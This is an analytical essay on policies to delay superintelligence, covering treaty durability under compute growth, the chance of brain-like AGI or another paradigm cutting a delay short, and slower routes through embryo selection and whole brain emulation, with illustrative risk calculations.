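One of Plan A's authors has given estimates that point the other way: a 95% chance of a great future with ten years of a well-executed Plan A, 50% with a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps alone, and 20% with no slowdown. But this compares a well-executed Plan A with compute caps that make no exception for safety research. A fairer comparison would use a compute-limited plan that reserved chips for safety research.

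### How long an agreement could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how growing compute affects a pause between two rival countries. The trailing country needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If both stop, the gap in capability stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. If the trailing country secretly resumed research later in the pause, it could therefore close the gap faster, and the leader would have less time to notice and respond.

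Gan combines this with a simple game. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and its rival doesn't respond in time. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal a violation, and w the number of months in which a response would still help. The violation goes undetected for too long with probability e^(−m × w). Breaking the agreement is then worth

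3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w)).

Breaking the agreement is no better than complying if m × w is at least 0.383, so a shorter window (w) requires more monitoring (m). But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the cost Gan assumes, this limits m to 0.0556, so the agreement needs a window of at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Months left to respond | Monitoring needed (m) | Worth paying for? |
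|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | no |

In the example of a three-year pause, with compute doubling every six months, cooperation stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. If compute doubles every three months, that happens at month 10.9. If the countries agree to do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, which extends the agreement to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree.

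These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence about what governments value. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival brings a decisive advantage. In the example, the leader resumes after its scheduled pause and still finishes the takeoff first. If only finishing first mattered, a secret advance by the country behind would fail, and the shrinking window would matter much less.

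The mechanism is more reliable than the dates, and it is a problem for Plan A's five-year pause. Gan gives a formula for two equally capable countries that would each need a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's example, their agreement lasts until month 12.4. Under Plan A, compute would double about every 18 months after 2033. At that rate, the formula has the agreement lasting until about month 31, about half of the planned pause. Cheaper monitoring could make up some of the difference.

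Plan A would also make the two countries more evenly matched. According to Davidson's article, China would go from about a tenth of America's compute before the deal to more than half of it by 2040. Gan finds that evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. A country six months behind but with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring. China may not sign unless the deal brings it closer to equality, but that would make the agreement harder to keep.

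If compute stopped growing, Gan's window would stop shrinking, which is a good reason to include chips in any agreement that has to last many years. The time to respond could then shrink only as people learned to do more with existing chips, and MIRI's ban on research would slow that too.

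## A different kind of AI arriving during the delay

Even if every country complies with an agreement to hold back large language models, the delay will end early if someone builds superintelligence by another method.

The surviving delay is the part of an intended delay that remains after other routes have delivered the same capability. Suppose the current route would produce superintelligence at time T1, governments delay it by d years, and another route produces it at T2, which is later than T1. Then

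surviving delay = the smaller of d and T2 − T1.

If language models would reach superintelligence in 2030 and governments hold them back for 15 years, but another method gets there in 2037, superintelligence is delayed by only seven years. Extending the agreement to 30 years wouldn't lengthen that delay.

Nobody knows T2, but a simple model shows how the uncertainty matters. Suppose that from T1 onwards the other route has a constant rate of arrival, h, each year. The average surviving delay is then (1 − e^(−h × d)) / h, which gives these figures:

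| Intended delay | Average surviving delay if h is 5% a year | If h is 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 20 years | 12.6 years | 8.6 years |
| 40 years | 17.3 years | 9.8 years |

Even a permanent ban gains only 20 years on average at the lower rate and 10 at the higher one. The early years of a delay are the most likely to pass before a different kind of AI arrives.

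### When the other route is more dangerous

Safety researchers would have spent the delay mostly on language models, and the AI that arrived might be a kind they hardly understood. This may be a worse problem than losing part of the delay.

Here are some invented numbers. The risk of catastrophe is 40% with no delay, 20% after the full delay, and 50% if another route comes first. If p is the chance that another route comes first, the risk with a delay is

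50% × p + 20% × (1 − p) = 20% + 30% × p.

The delay reduces the 40% risk only if p is less than two thirds. It lowers the risk to 27.5% if p is 25%, but raises it to 44% if p is 80%.

The threshold depends heavily on the guess that the other route carries a 50% risk. If that risk were 80%, the delay would help only if p were below one third. If it were 35%, the delay would help for any value of p, because both outcomes would carry a risk below 40%.

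The example also assumes that without a delay, language models reach superintelligence first and the other method no longer matters. Someone who expects the other method to arrive anyway, and thinks it very dangerous, should estimate the risk without a delay as much higher than 40%.

### Byrnes's case for brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the most detailed case that another method is coming. Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects brain-like AGI, built on a learning algorithm similar to the human brain's, and guessed in 2025 that it was probably 5 to 25 years away.

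The argument starts from the claim that the brain proves such an algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure. Byrnes thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out knowing almost nothing. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which is small. Byrnes, like Yudkowsky, stresses how little that design differs from a chimpanzee's, yet humans used it to develop farming, science and rockets. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and none has led to a simulation that does anything impressive.

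In Byrnes's view, language models lack this algorithm and get nearly all their ability from imitating human text. Children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy invented their own sign language, but a language model trained on text with no grammar wouldn't start producing grammatical sentences.

Byrnes guesses, from his views about what the brain computes, that human-level AI at human speed needs only about one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a good home computer. He thinks this would be enough to train it as well as run it. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, and to train the AI from scratch to adult human level in a couple of weeks.

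For anyone planning a delay, the most important question is how much work separates an unimpressive brain-like system from a superintelligent one. Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years, which 15 people could finish within two years. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the group behind Plan A, developers and AIs do millions of person-years of work to cross the same gap.

His reason is that brain-like AGI would have to work things out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, whereas a language model becomes useful early by imitating people and repeating what they already know. By the time a brain-like system can do valuable work that language models can't, its algorithm must be nearly complete. Developers could then make it larger, run it faster or start a million copies. If they got stuck, they could search about 100,000 neuroscience papers for techniques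 the brain uses that they had missed.

Byrnes concludes that the system would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, and possibly within a week. The hardware would already exist, as it would for a seed AI that depended on a late insight.

If he is right, limits on language models would achieve little. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train a superintelligence. The researchers now looking for it experiment with small models and publish their results, which governments would find very hard to stop. Such a project could easily fit under the compute limit in MIRI's draft treaty. An H100 does at most about 10^15 operations a second. Ten of them running for two weeks at 40% of that speed would do about 5 × 10^21 operations. The draft doesn't restrict training runs below 10^22, twice that amount, so only its ban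 on research would apply.

Byrnes still wants AGI to come later and thinks slightly helpful measures are worth taking. But he thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, so on his view there is no T1. Holding them back would then delay superintelligence only if it also slowed the search for the other method.

### Why nobody has found it

A simple algorithm that could do all human work would be worth trillions, so one might expect somebody to have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that people could have made many years earlier, but he gives a few examples of such leaps, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a better-shaped baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

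The bat and the suitcase are weak support for a claim about superintelligence, since neither changed much. Nuclear chain reactions are a better comparison. Physicists built the first pile about four years after the discovery of fission, but they couldn't have built it much earlier because they lacked the theory. Byrnes replies that AI may also be missing a piece of theory. That is possible, and it would explain why many years of profit-seeking haven't produced brain-like AGI.

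Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example. This 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed was still unsolved in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes pointed out that this didn't mean the proof had to be complicated, because many proofs that were hard to find look elegant afterwards.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that independent mathematicians verified every step with several checking programs. No version exists that people can follow. Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's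 *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026).

The proof supports part of what Byrnes said. Mathematicians failed for 167 years to find a proof that existed, so neuroscientists' failure to find the brain's algorithm doesn't show that it can't be found. The result also makes past failure a less reassuring guide to the next few years, now that AI can help with the search.

But the only known proof of the Riemann hypothesis is gigantic, so the hypothesis no longer looks like a case where everyone missed a simple idea. A short proof might still turn up. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge steering the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, so the central argument may be much smaller than the code. For now, Byrnes has a better example in causal inference, the study of how to tell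 causes from correlations. Researchers were confused about it for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

### Whether it would arrive suddenly

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that people would build a weaker version of any new paradigm first. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research with a much less efficient version on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Language models also have a simple core, which Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain, but developers needed years to get from that core to today's models.

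Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates that each tenfold increase in compute improved its play by two to four standard deviations of human skill. (A player two standard deviations above average is better than about 98% of players.) At that rate, going from skilled human play to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

That objection is weak if Byrnes is right about the starting compute, because 300 gaming GPUs are easy to buy. It is stronger if gains come more slowly. Greenblatt expects about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute when AI matches top humans. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times the starting compute, so even a project that began on one gaming GPU would need a large data centre.

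Another reader argued that because natural selection works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate innovations. If there are 20 and each is hard to find, researchers might build a modest AGI with a few of them and need years to discover the rest. Someone replied that engineers who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might see nothing work until they added the last piece, even though inventors had developed it gradually. Byrnes himself replied that partial versions may well work, but won't impress anybody who already has language models.

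This seems right about public attention, but less so about specialists. Byrnes allows that some early version may make money in robotics. A robotics company might pay for one that learned new movements unusually well, and other researchers would notice. So there could be some warning, though perhaps not the kind that would lead governments to act.

Greenblatt estimated about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or their equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks before a larger group has built powerful AI. But he excluded worlds in which other groups deliberately hold back for a long time, for example because of regulation. A long delay would create such a world and give the small team many more years to succeed before anyone overtook it, so the chance should be higher than 3%.

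He thinks less extreme jumps are more likely. He puts the chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and at about 20% at any time before extreme superintelligence. A two-year jump would shorten a ten-year delay but leave most of it intact.

### Byrnes's 2026 update

The dispute is partly about how much room for improvement a new method leaves. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If every new kind of AI needs a long series of improvements like that, brain-like AGI will be inefficient at first and take years to become dangerous.

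In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that this history is misleading. Apart from the transformer itself and a correction to the balance between model size and data, he thinks better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He illustrates this with nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs about 600 times less to train. His rough guess at the causes is:

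| Cause | Saving |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 times |
| Code better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 times |

Brain-like AGI wouldn't depend on human text for its abilities, so Byrnes doesn't think its developers would have a long series of data improvements to make. Its training runs would also be small, so developers could test ideas faster. In July 2026 he added a note to his original essay saying that the history of language models gives little reason to expect a slow takeoff from brain-like AGI.

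Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that one case is weak evidence about another. He takes his figure of 30% a year to mean that people quickly get close to the best a method can do, but it could also mean that real improvements are hard to find. If brain-like AGI began a thousand times less efficient than the brain, as in Greenblatt's illustration, and improved by 30% a year, it would take 26 years to catch up. The update makes a sudden takeoff somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't establish how inefficient the first version would be.

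### If language models get there first, or find the way

A new paradigm can't cut a delay short if language models reach superintelligence before anyone has developed it. Byrnes doesn't believe they will, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he didn't argue the point beyond saying that we would find out fairly soon. Greenblatt gave a 65% chance that language models are the main route to AGI, if AGI comes before 2035. His figure for superintelligence was much lower, perhaps 30%, and he said he was even more confused about it. If his numbers are right, a different route to superintelligence is quite likely even if language models do most human work first.

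Language models might also discover the other route. Byrnes expected them to help with the search only in the way that Google or a good programming library would. The Riemann proof is evidence that they can contribute more than that. Alpöge guided the work, but according to MoveTheNeedle.news, he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

A program can check each step of a proof, but to evaluate a learning algorithm, researchers have to train something and see how well it learns. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI needs little compute, though, a language model could propose a thousand algorithms, test each on a single chip, and build on the best. The less compute brain-like AGI needs, the easier it should be for language models to find it. His low compute estimate therefore makes it harder to believe that language models would contribute as little as he expects.

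Byrnes also answers that it doesn't much matter to him who finds the new paradigm, since the danger he studies begins afterwards. But it matters a great deal for a delay, because a treaty that stops new training runs while letting people keep using existing models leaves researchers with a very powerful tool for finding a way around the treaty.

### How soon a new paradigm might come

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) addresses people who think AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far off. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer, the last advance of its size, came nine years before the essay, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 16 years before the essay.

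To turn this into a probability, suppose that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between one great advance and the next. If a years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next comes within t years is

t / (a + t).

| Within | An advance as big as the transformer (a = 9) | As big as deep learning (a = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
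| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 20 years | 69% | 56% |

Alexander estimates a 25% chance that a different kind of AI will arrive within three to five years, depending on how big the advance has to be. He thinks the wait will probably be shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will soon add to their number.

Suppose that language models were now about to become superintelligent, and that an advance as big as the transformer would be enough to open another route. With the invented risks above, p would reach two thirds after 18 years, and a longer delay would do more harm than good. If the advance had to be as big as deep learning, the limit would be 32 years.

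These figures are very rough. They depend on which landmarks on Alexander's list count as paradigms, since the gaps between them range from two to 43 years. An advance as big as the transformer also might not lead to superintelligence. The rule is most useful as a reason not to assume that the chance is close to zero or will stay small for decades.

Alexander adds that a new paradigm could become powerful much faster than the last one did. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. Because the data centres now exist, a leading company that believed in a new method could immediately give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

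Byrnes and Alexander both expect a short gap between discovery and superintelligence, but for different reasons. The difference matters for policy because governments that already control data centres can stop a new method that needs one, but not a method that needs only a gaming GPU. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. A training run of that size would need approval under MIRI's draft treaty, whatever method it used. The draft would therefore cover a brain-like AGI about as efficient as that estimate of the brain, but could miss one that needed as little compute as Byrnes expects.

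### Whether limits push researchers towards other methods

So far T2 has been a fixed date, but a restriction on language models could move it. Suppose language models would reach superintelligence in 2030 and the other route in 2038, and governments intend a ten-year delay. If the restriction doesn't affect the other route, the actual delay is eight years. If it moves people and money into the other route and brings it forward by three years, the delay is only five years. If it deprives researchers on that route of tools and compute and sets them back by four years, the delay lasts the full ten years.

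There is good reason to expect that a legal limit on language models would divert some research to other kinds of AI. Alexander thinks leading companies avoid new paradigms because they can still get results by scaling up language models. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had, and then progress would resume. A legal limit would affect a company in much the same way as a technical one. The company would still have its researchers, investors and chips, and a strong reason to find a method the law didn't cover.

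Byrnes also worries that campaigns against AI could help researchers who are trying to replace language models. The campaigns mostly talk about language models, so these researchers can present themselves as allies. He says almost everyone he can think of in this field describes the work in terms that sound like safety, such as "robustness" or "controllability". He thinks most of them are sincere, which would make them more convincing to regulators. A government that disliked language models might even fund their work.

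However, the new route may also need much of the compute that the restriction would take away. Most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced to better algorithms appear only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as moderate evidence that limiting algorithms won't work unless governments also limit compute. Anyone who doubts Byrnes's estimate of how much compute the new route needs should therefore expect a general limit on compute to slow other neural-network methods as well.

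Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 researchers work on language models and 2,000 on other paradigms, which need another 20,000 researcher-years of work. At the present rate, that takes ten years. A restriction then eliminates half of the language-model jobs, and a tenth of the people who lose them switch to other paradigms. That brings the number of researchers on other paradigms to 7,000, enough to finish the work in less than three years. If the loss of compute and tools makes each of them half as productive, the work takes 5.7 years. In this example, the restriction delays the other paradigms only if it cuts productivity by more than 71%.

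This probably exaggerates the effect of diversion, because some work has to happen in sequence and newcomers need time to learn a different field. The base rate also supports the sceptics. A member of the Plan A team has replied to such worries that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that the plan gives no clear reason to expect much more effort on them. Plan A at least lets companies keep improving language models with more chips, and its limits on algorithms would cover new paradigms. The reply would be much less convincing for a ban that put tens of thousands of AI researchers out of work and left other methods legal.

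A rule about language models therefore gives companies a reason to look for a different design. Limiting the size of any training run removes that reason, unless the new design needs very little compute. To deal with that case, one critic of Plan A wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as they do with some military technology. Byrnes considers anything like this extremely unlikely. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the courts struck down the restrictions. Publication limits would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a new method was safe.

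Safety researchers can prepare for another route even if nobody can block it. Byrnes points out that if the next paradigm resembles the brain, researchers can study brains now, before anyone has built such an AI. Suppose, in the invented example, that moving some safety work from language models to other kinds of AI raised the risk after a full delay from 20% to 22%, but lowered the risk from another route arriving first from 50% to 40%. The move would lower the total risk if the chance of another route coming first were more than one in six. Whatever that chance, the total risk after the move could not exceed the 40% that people would have faced without a delay.

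## Slower routes through human enhancement and brain emulation

It isn't always bad if another route to superintelligence arrives while AI is delayed. Some people want to delay AI so that human minds, improved by biology or copied into computers, can become much more capable first. Biological enhancement is slow because children take about twenty years to grow up, and brain emulation is slow because nobody can yet scan a whole human brain in enough detail to copy it.

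In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered five routes: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, implants that connect brains to computers, and better networks and organisations of people. He expected AI to reach the highest level of intelligence in the end, partly because transistors work about ten million times faster than neurons. He had little hope for implants. Human eyes already send the brain nearly ten million bits a second, so a faster connection wouldn't help much unless the brain could also think faster. An implant that did the extra thinking would be an AI, and it would work just as well outside the skull.

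### Why the order matters

Bostrom argued that the order in which dangerous technologies arrive matters, as well as the dates. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, carries a 10% risk. A superintelligence that went well could keep nanotechnology safe, but nanotechnology wouldn't make superintelligence any safer. The total risk is 20% if superintelligence is built first and 28% if nanotechnology is built first (10%, plus 20% of the remaining 90%).

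The same reasoning supports enhancing people before building AI if enhanced people would make AI safer and enhancement adds little danger of its own. The case for brain emulation is less clear, because emulations might be dangerous themselves.

### Choosing embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and then choose an embryo to implant. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, so parents could choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this would raise IQ if scientists knew the effects of all the common variants involved:

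| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for five generations | less than 65 |
| Best of 10, for ten generations | less than 130 |

The figures for a single generation fit a simple formula:

gain = 7.5 × r × i.

Genetic differences between one couple's embryos typically produce a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The accuracy of the score is r, which is 1 for a perfect score, and i is how many standard deviations the best embryo usually lies above the average one. The value of i is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about seven points, even with a perfect score.

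Real couples gain less. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, IVF may give a couple as many as ten embryos. A couple choosing from five embryos (i = 1.16) using a score with r = 0.5 would gain about four points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, calculated that choosing the best of ten would gain about three points with the scores available in 2016, and at most nine with scores based on common variants.

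Companies already sell embryo selection by polygenic score. Genomic Prediction announced the first baby whose parents chose it this way in 2021, and Live Science (2026) lists Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus among the company's competitors. A UC Davis magazine cites a 2025 report that some parents were paying up to $50,000 for tests marketed as screening embryos for IQ.

Researchers still dispute what the scores measure. A score might predict a child's IQ partly because parents with certain genes also provide a certain kind of home, which wouldn't help anyone choosing between embryos. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on siblings, which is the right kind of test because siblings mostly share a home, and reports that the genes themselves have an effect. But *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that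 selection has limited use for continuous traits such as intelligence, and even a perfect score would be limited by the small number of embryos.

Small gains could still matter at the top of the range. If a tenth of parents use selection and their children gain six points each, the average IQ of that generation rises by only 0.6 points, but the number of people above 145 rises by about a quarter. More people could then do difficult research, though none would be anything like a superintelligence.

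### Waiting for a generation to grow up

Bostrom expected scientists to need five to ten years to gather the genetic data. He allowed another ten years for many parents to start using selection, and 20 to 25 for the children to grow up and start work. The data now exist, at least in part, but a child born in 2027 who becomes a researcher at 25 won't start until 2052.

The same wait limits how quickly enhancement can build on itself. Enhanced scientists might invent better methods of enhancement, but the children who benefited would need another two decades to grow up. Even if each round produced a large gain, a takeoff by this route would last for generations and be visible to everyone.

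Iterated embryo selection could fit many rounds of selection into a few years. Scientists would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat. At six months a round, ten rounds would take five years, and the children might be cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) discusses why the technique matters for AI safety. However, scientists can't yet make usable human eggs from stem cells, and SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* still describes the technology as a goal. The children would also take as long as any others to grow up, so governments would have about twenty years' notice.

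A pause meant to give enhancement time to work would therefore have to last at least 25 years. If other routes to superintelligence have a 5% yearly rate of arrival, as in the earlier example, there is a 29% chance that none arrives in that time. At a 10% rate, the chance falls to 8%.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, but it looks much harder. kman, who co-wrote an essay on editing the genes of adult brains, said in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A that the essay had been far too optimistic and that the idea needs big breakthroughs. Another participant explained that the brain fixes many of its connections as it matures. Genes that affect intelligence may act mostly in childhood, in which case changing them later would achieve little.

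### Whether cleverer people would handle AI better

Cleverer people would presumably speed up both AI research and alignment research. If both sped up equally, AI would arrive sooner, with the same amount of alignment work done. For example, if AI is 20 years away and alignment needs 40 years of work, both at today's pace, alignment would still be only half done when AI arrived.

| Effect of enhancement | Years until AI | Alignment work done by then |
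|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 of 40 |
| Both go twice as fast | 10 | 20 of 40 |
| AI twice as fast, alignment three times | 10 | 30 of 40 |
| AI three times as fast, alignment twice | 6.7 | 13 of 40 |

Bostrom expected human enhancement to help alignment research more than it helped AI research. He thought alignment depended mainly on foresight and theory, where exceptional ability matters most, while AI research depended more on trial and error. He also thought smarter societies would be more likely to see why alignment needed solving.

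His first reason is weaker than it was in 2014, because safety researchers now learn a lot from experiments too. But AI research also needs chips and power stations, which take time to build no matter how clever the staff are. So there is still some reason to expect cleverer researchers to help alignment more than AI research, at least if they choose to work on alignment.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, doubts that human enhancement would reduce takeoff risk. When a reader asked why the group's scenario for a longer shutdown left it out, he replied that enhanced children might race to build superintelligence and, being smarter, get there faster. He said brain implants could have the same effect. If early versions made people slightly insane, a million users might be trying to build superintelligence in their basements while scientists were still working on a safer version. He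 added that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already highly intelligent.

The reader replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the racers. They also offered a reversal test, in which anyone who doubts that more of something would be good considers whether less of it would be better. If everyone's IQ were 45 points (three standard deviations) lower, people might never notice the dangers of superintelligence. With IQs 45 points higher, they would probably have options that nobody today has thought of.

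This test is less decisive than it looks, because a world 45 points lower might never build superintelligence. It could be worse in almost every other way and still have a lower takeoff risk. Kokotajlo's evidence from the AI companies is also weak, since they hire for intelligence and would employ very clever people even if most clever people opposed racing. But his argument requires only a few enhanced people to race, whereas the reader's requires the majority to be able to stop them, which depends on whether governments can enforce a pause.

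Kokotajlo was also thinking of a few young geniuses, whereas the reader was thinking of a whole population. Kokotajlo thought raising everyone's IQ by 45 points would take at least 40 years, and probably more than 60, since most parents wouldn't accept the technology until the first enhanced children had grown up. Another participant thought genetic methods could very likely add 30 points in a single generation, and fairly likely 45 to 90. Even 30 points is more than Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for selecting the best of 1,000 embryos, so it would take something like iterated selection.

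How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is. The reader suspected that people today might be further from solving it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If so, a few more decades of ordinary research wouldn't be enough, and the chance to develop better minds might be the main reason to want a long pause. Kokotajlo expects other improvements, such as reliable lie detectors and better public reasoning, to help.

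### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

To emulate a brain, scientists would preserve it and scan it finely enough to see the connections between its neurons. They would then turn the images into a model of what each neuron does and run the model on a computer. Bostrom pointed out that they wouldn't need to understand how people think, only how the brain's parts work.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* defines an emulation as a model that reproduces the processes inside a brain, whereas a simulation may produce the same behaviour by any means. By that standard, nobody has convincingly emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose connections scientists mapped in the 1980s. They have since mapped the fruit fly's brain, but nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's full brain neuron by neuron. The announcement *The State of Brain Emulation Report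 2025 launched* describes a growing gap between what scientists can map and what they can record.

According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Mapping each neuron cost around $16,000 in 1986, and the report shows the cost falling towards $1 by 2030. Even at that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $86 billion.

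A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that a newer method, expansion microscopy, could be much cheaper. The method, which destroys the brain, swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary optical microscopes can resolve the connections between neurons. With faster optics, about 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year for roughly $4 billion.

Modelling a brain may be harder than scanning it. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, but they know much less about how its connections change over hours and days as a person learns. An emulation that left out those changes might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

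The memo forecasts that AGI will arrive before human brain emulation, and estimates that the first emulation would take about another year even with AGI's help. This is a problem for plans to use emulation as a substitute for AI, because if governments stop AI before AGI, people will have to do the scanning and modelling without that help. Fewer than 500 people now work on brain emulation, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

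Emulation would probably give more warning than a seed AI, because it needs large scanning centres and years of work on animals. But Bostrom noted that if accurate models of neurons came last, after the scans and computers were ready, an emulation might suddenly start working. In *Superintelligence 27*, her reading notes on his book, Grace also doubts that a takeoff through emulation would be slower than one through AI.

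### Brain-inspired AI before faithful copies

Bostrom's first worry about promoting brain emulation was that scientists might learn enough about the brain to build an AI with some of its methods long before they could copy a person. Such an AI would work in ways its makers didn't fully understand, and it wouldn't have human motives. Steven Byrnes fears a similar kind of brain-like AGI.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that between 5% and 95% of the way to an emulation, research mostly yields partial methods that AI companies can use, and that it greatly helps humanity only if it fully succeeds. The essay also objects to filling gaps in the data with machine learning. For example, if scientists can't work out how neurons change over a day, they might train a network to model those changes. The resulting emulation may learn well and behave like a person for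 30 seconds, then slowly become something else.

The harm depends on the kind of research. The same essay acknowledges that mapping the brain's wiring may be useful if nobody also works out its learning algorithm. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience currently contributes little to AI. That estimate would be far too low if Byrnes is right that the main thing AI lacks is one algorithm from the brain.

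### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom's other worry was that emulation might only postpone the dangerous step. AI would eventually outperform emulated people, so somebody would probably still build it. Humanity would then have to survive the arrival of emulations and, later, the arrival of superintelligent AI. If e is the risk from the first transition and s is the risk from the second for a world that has survived the first, then

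total risk = e + (1 − e) × s.

Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 40% risk. Emulation lowers the total only if it makes the later AI transition safe enough to compensate for the added danger:

| Risk from emulations (e) | Later AI risk (s) must be below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 14% |

Someone who puts the risk of going straight to AI at 10% would gain nothing from an emulation transition that carried the same risk, even if it made the later AI perfectly safe. This is why Bostrom thought developing emulation first was attractive only to people who were quite pessimistic about ordinary humans managing AI.

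The two worries can be combined. If e is 10% and s is 20%, the total risk is 28%. If an attempt at emulation also has a chance q of producing brain-inspired AI instead, and that AI carries a 50% risk, the total becomes 28% + 22% × q. This is worse than going straight to AI if q is above 55%. If brain-inspired AI carries an 80% risk, the threshold falls to 23%.

These numbers are invented, and the two risks in the first formula probably aren't independent. If emulations are handled badly because companies are racing, companies would probably race to build AI too.

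### Whether emulated people could do the safety work

The main reason to expect a lower s is that emulated people could work on AI safety. Bostrom imagined a project that had a six-month lead and ran its emulations 100,000 times as fast as a person. Each emulation would have 50,000 years to think about the problem before a rival appeared. Emulations would also start with human values, so nobody would have to define those values or train them in. The essay that calls emulation research harmful agrees that a true emulation would be mostly aligned and might be able to protect humanity from other AI.

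The 2026 memo makes this much less impressive. It estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100 chips and could run at most about five times as fast as a person. At that speed, each emulation could do two and a half years of thinking in six months. In Nate Soares's toy model, some alignment problems take one mind 25 years, so an emulation at that speed would still need five years.

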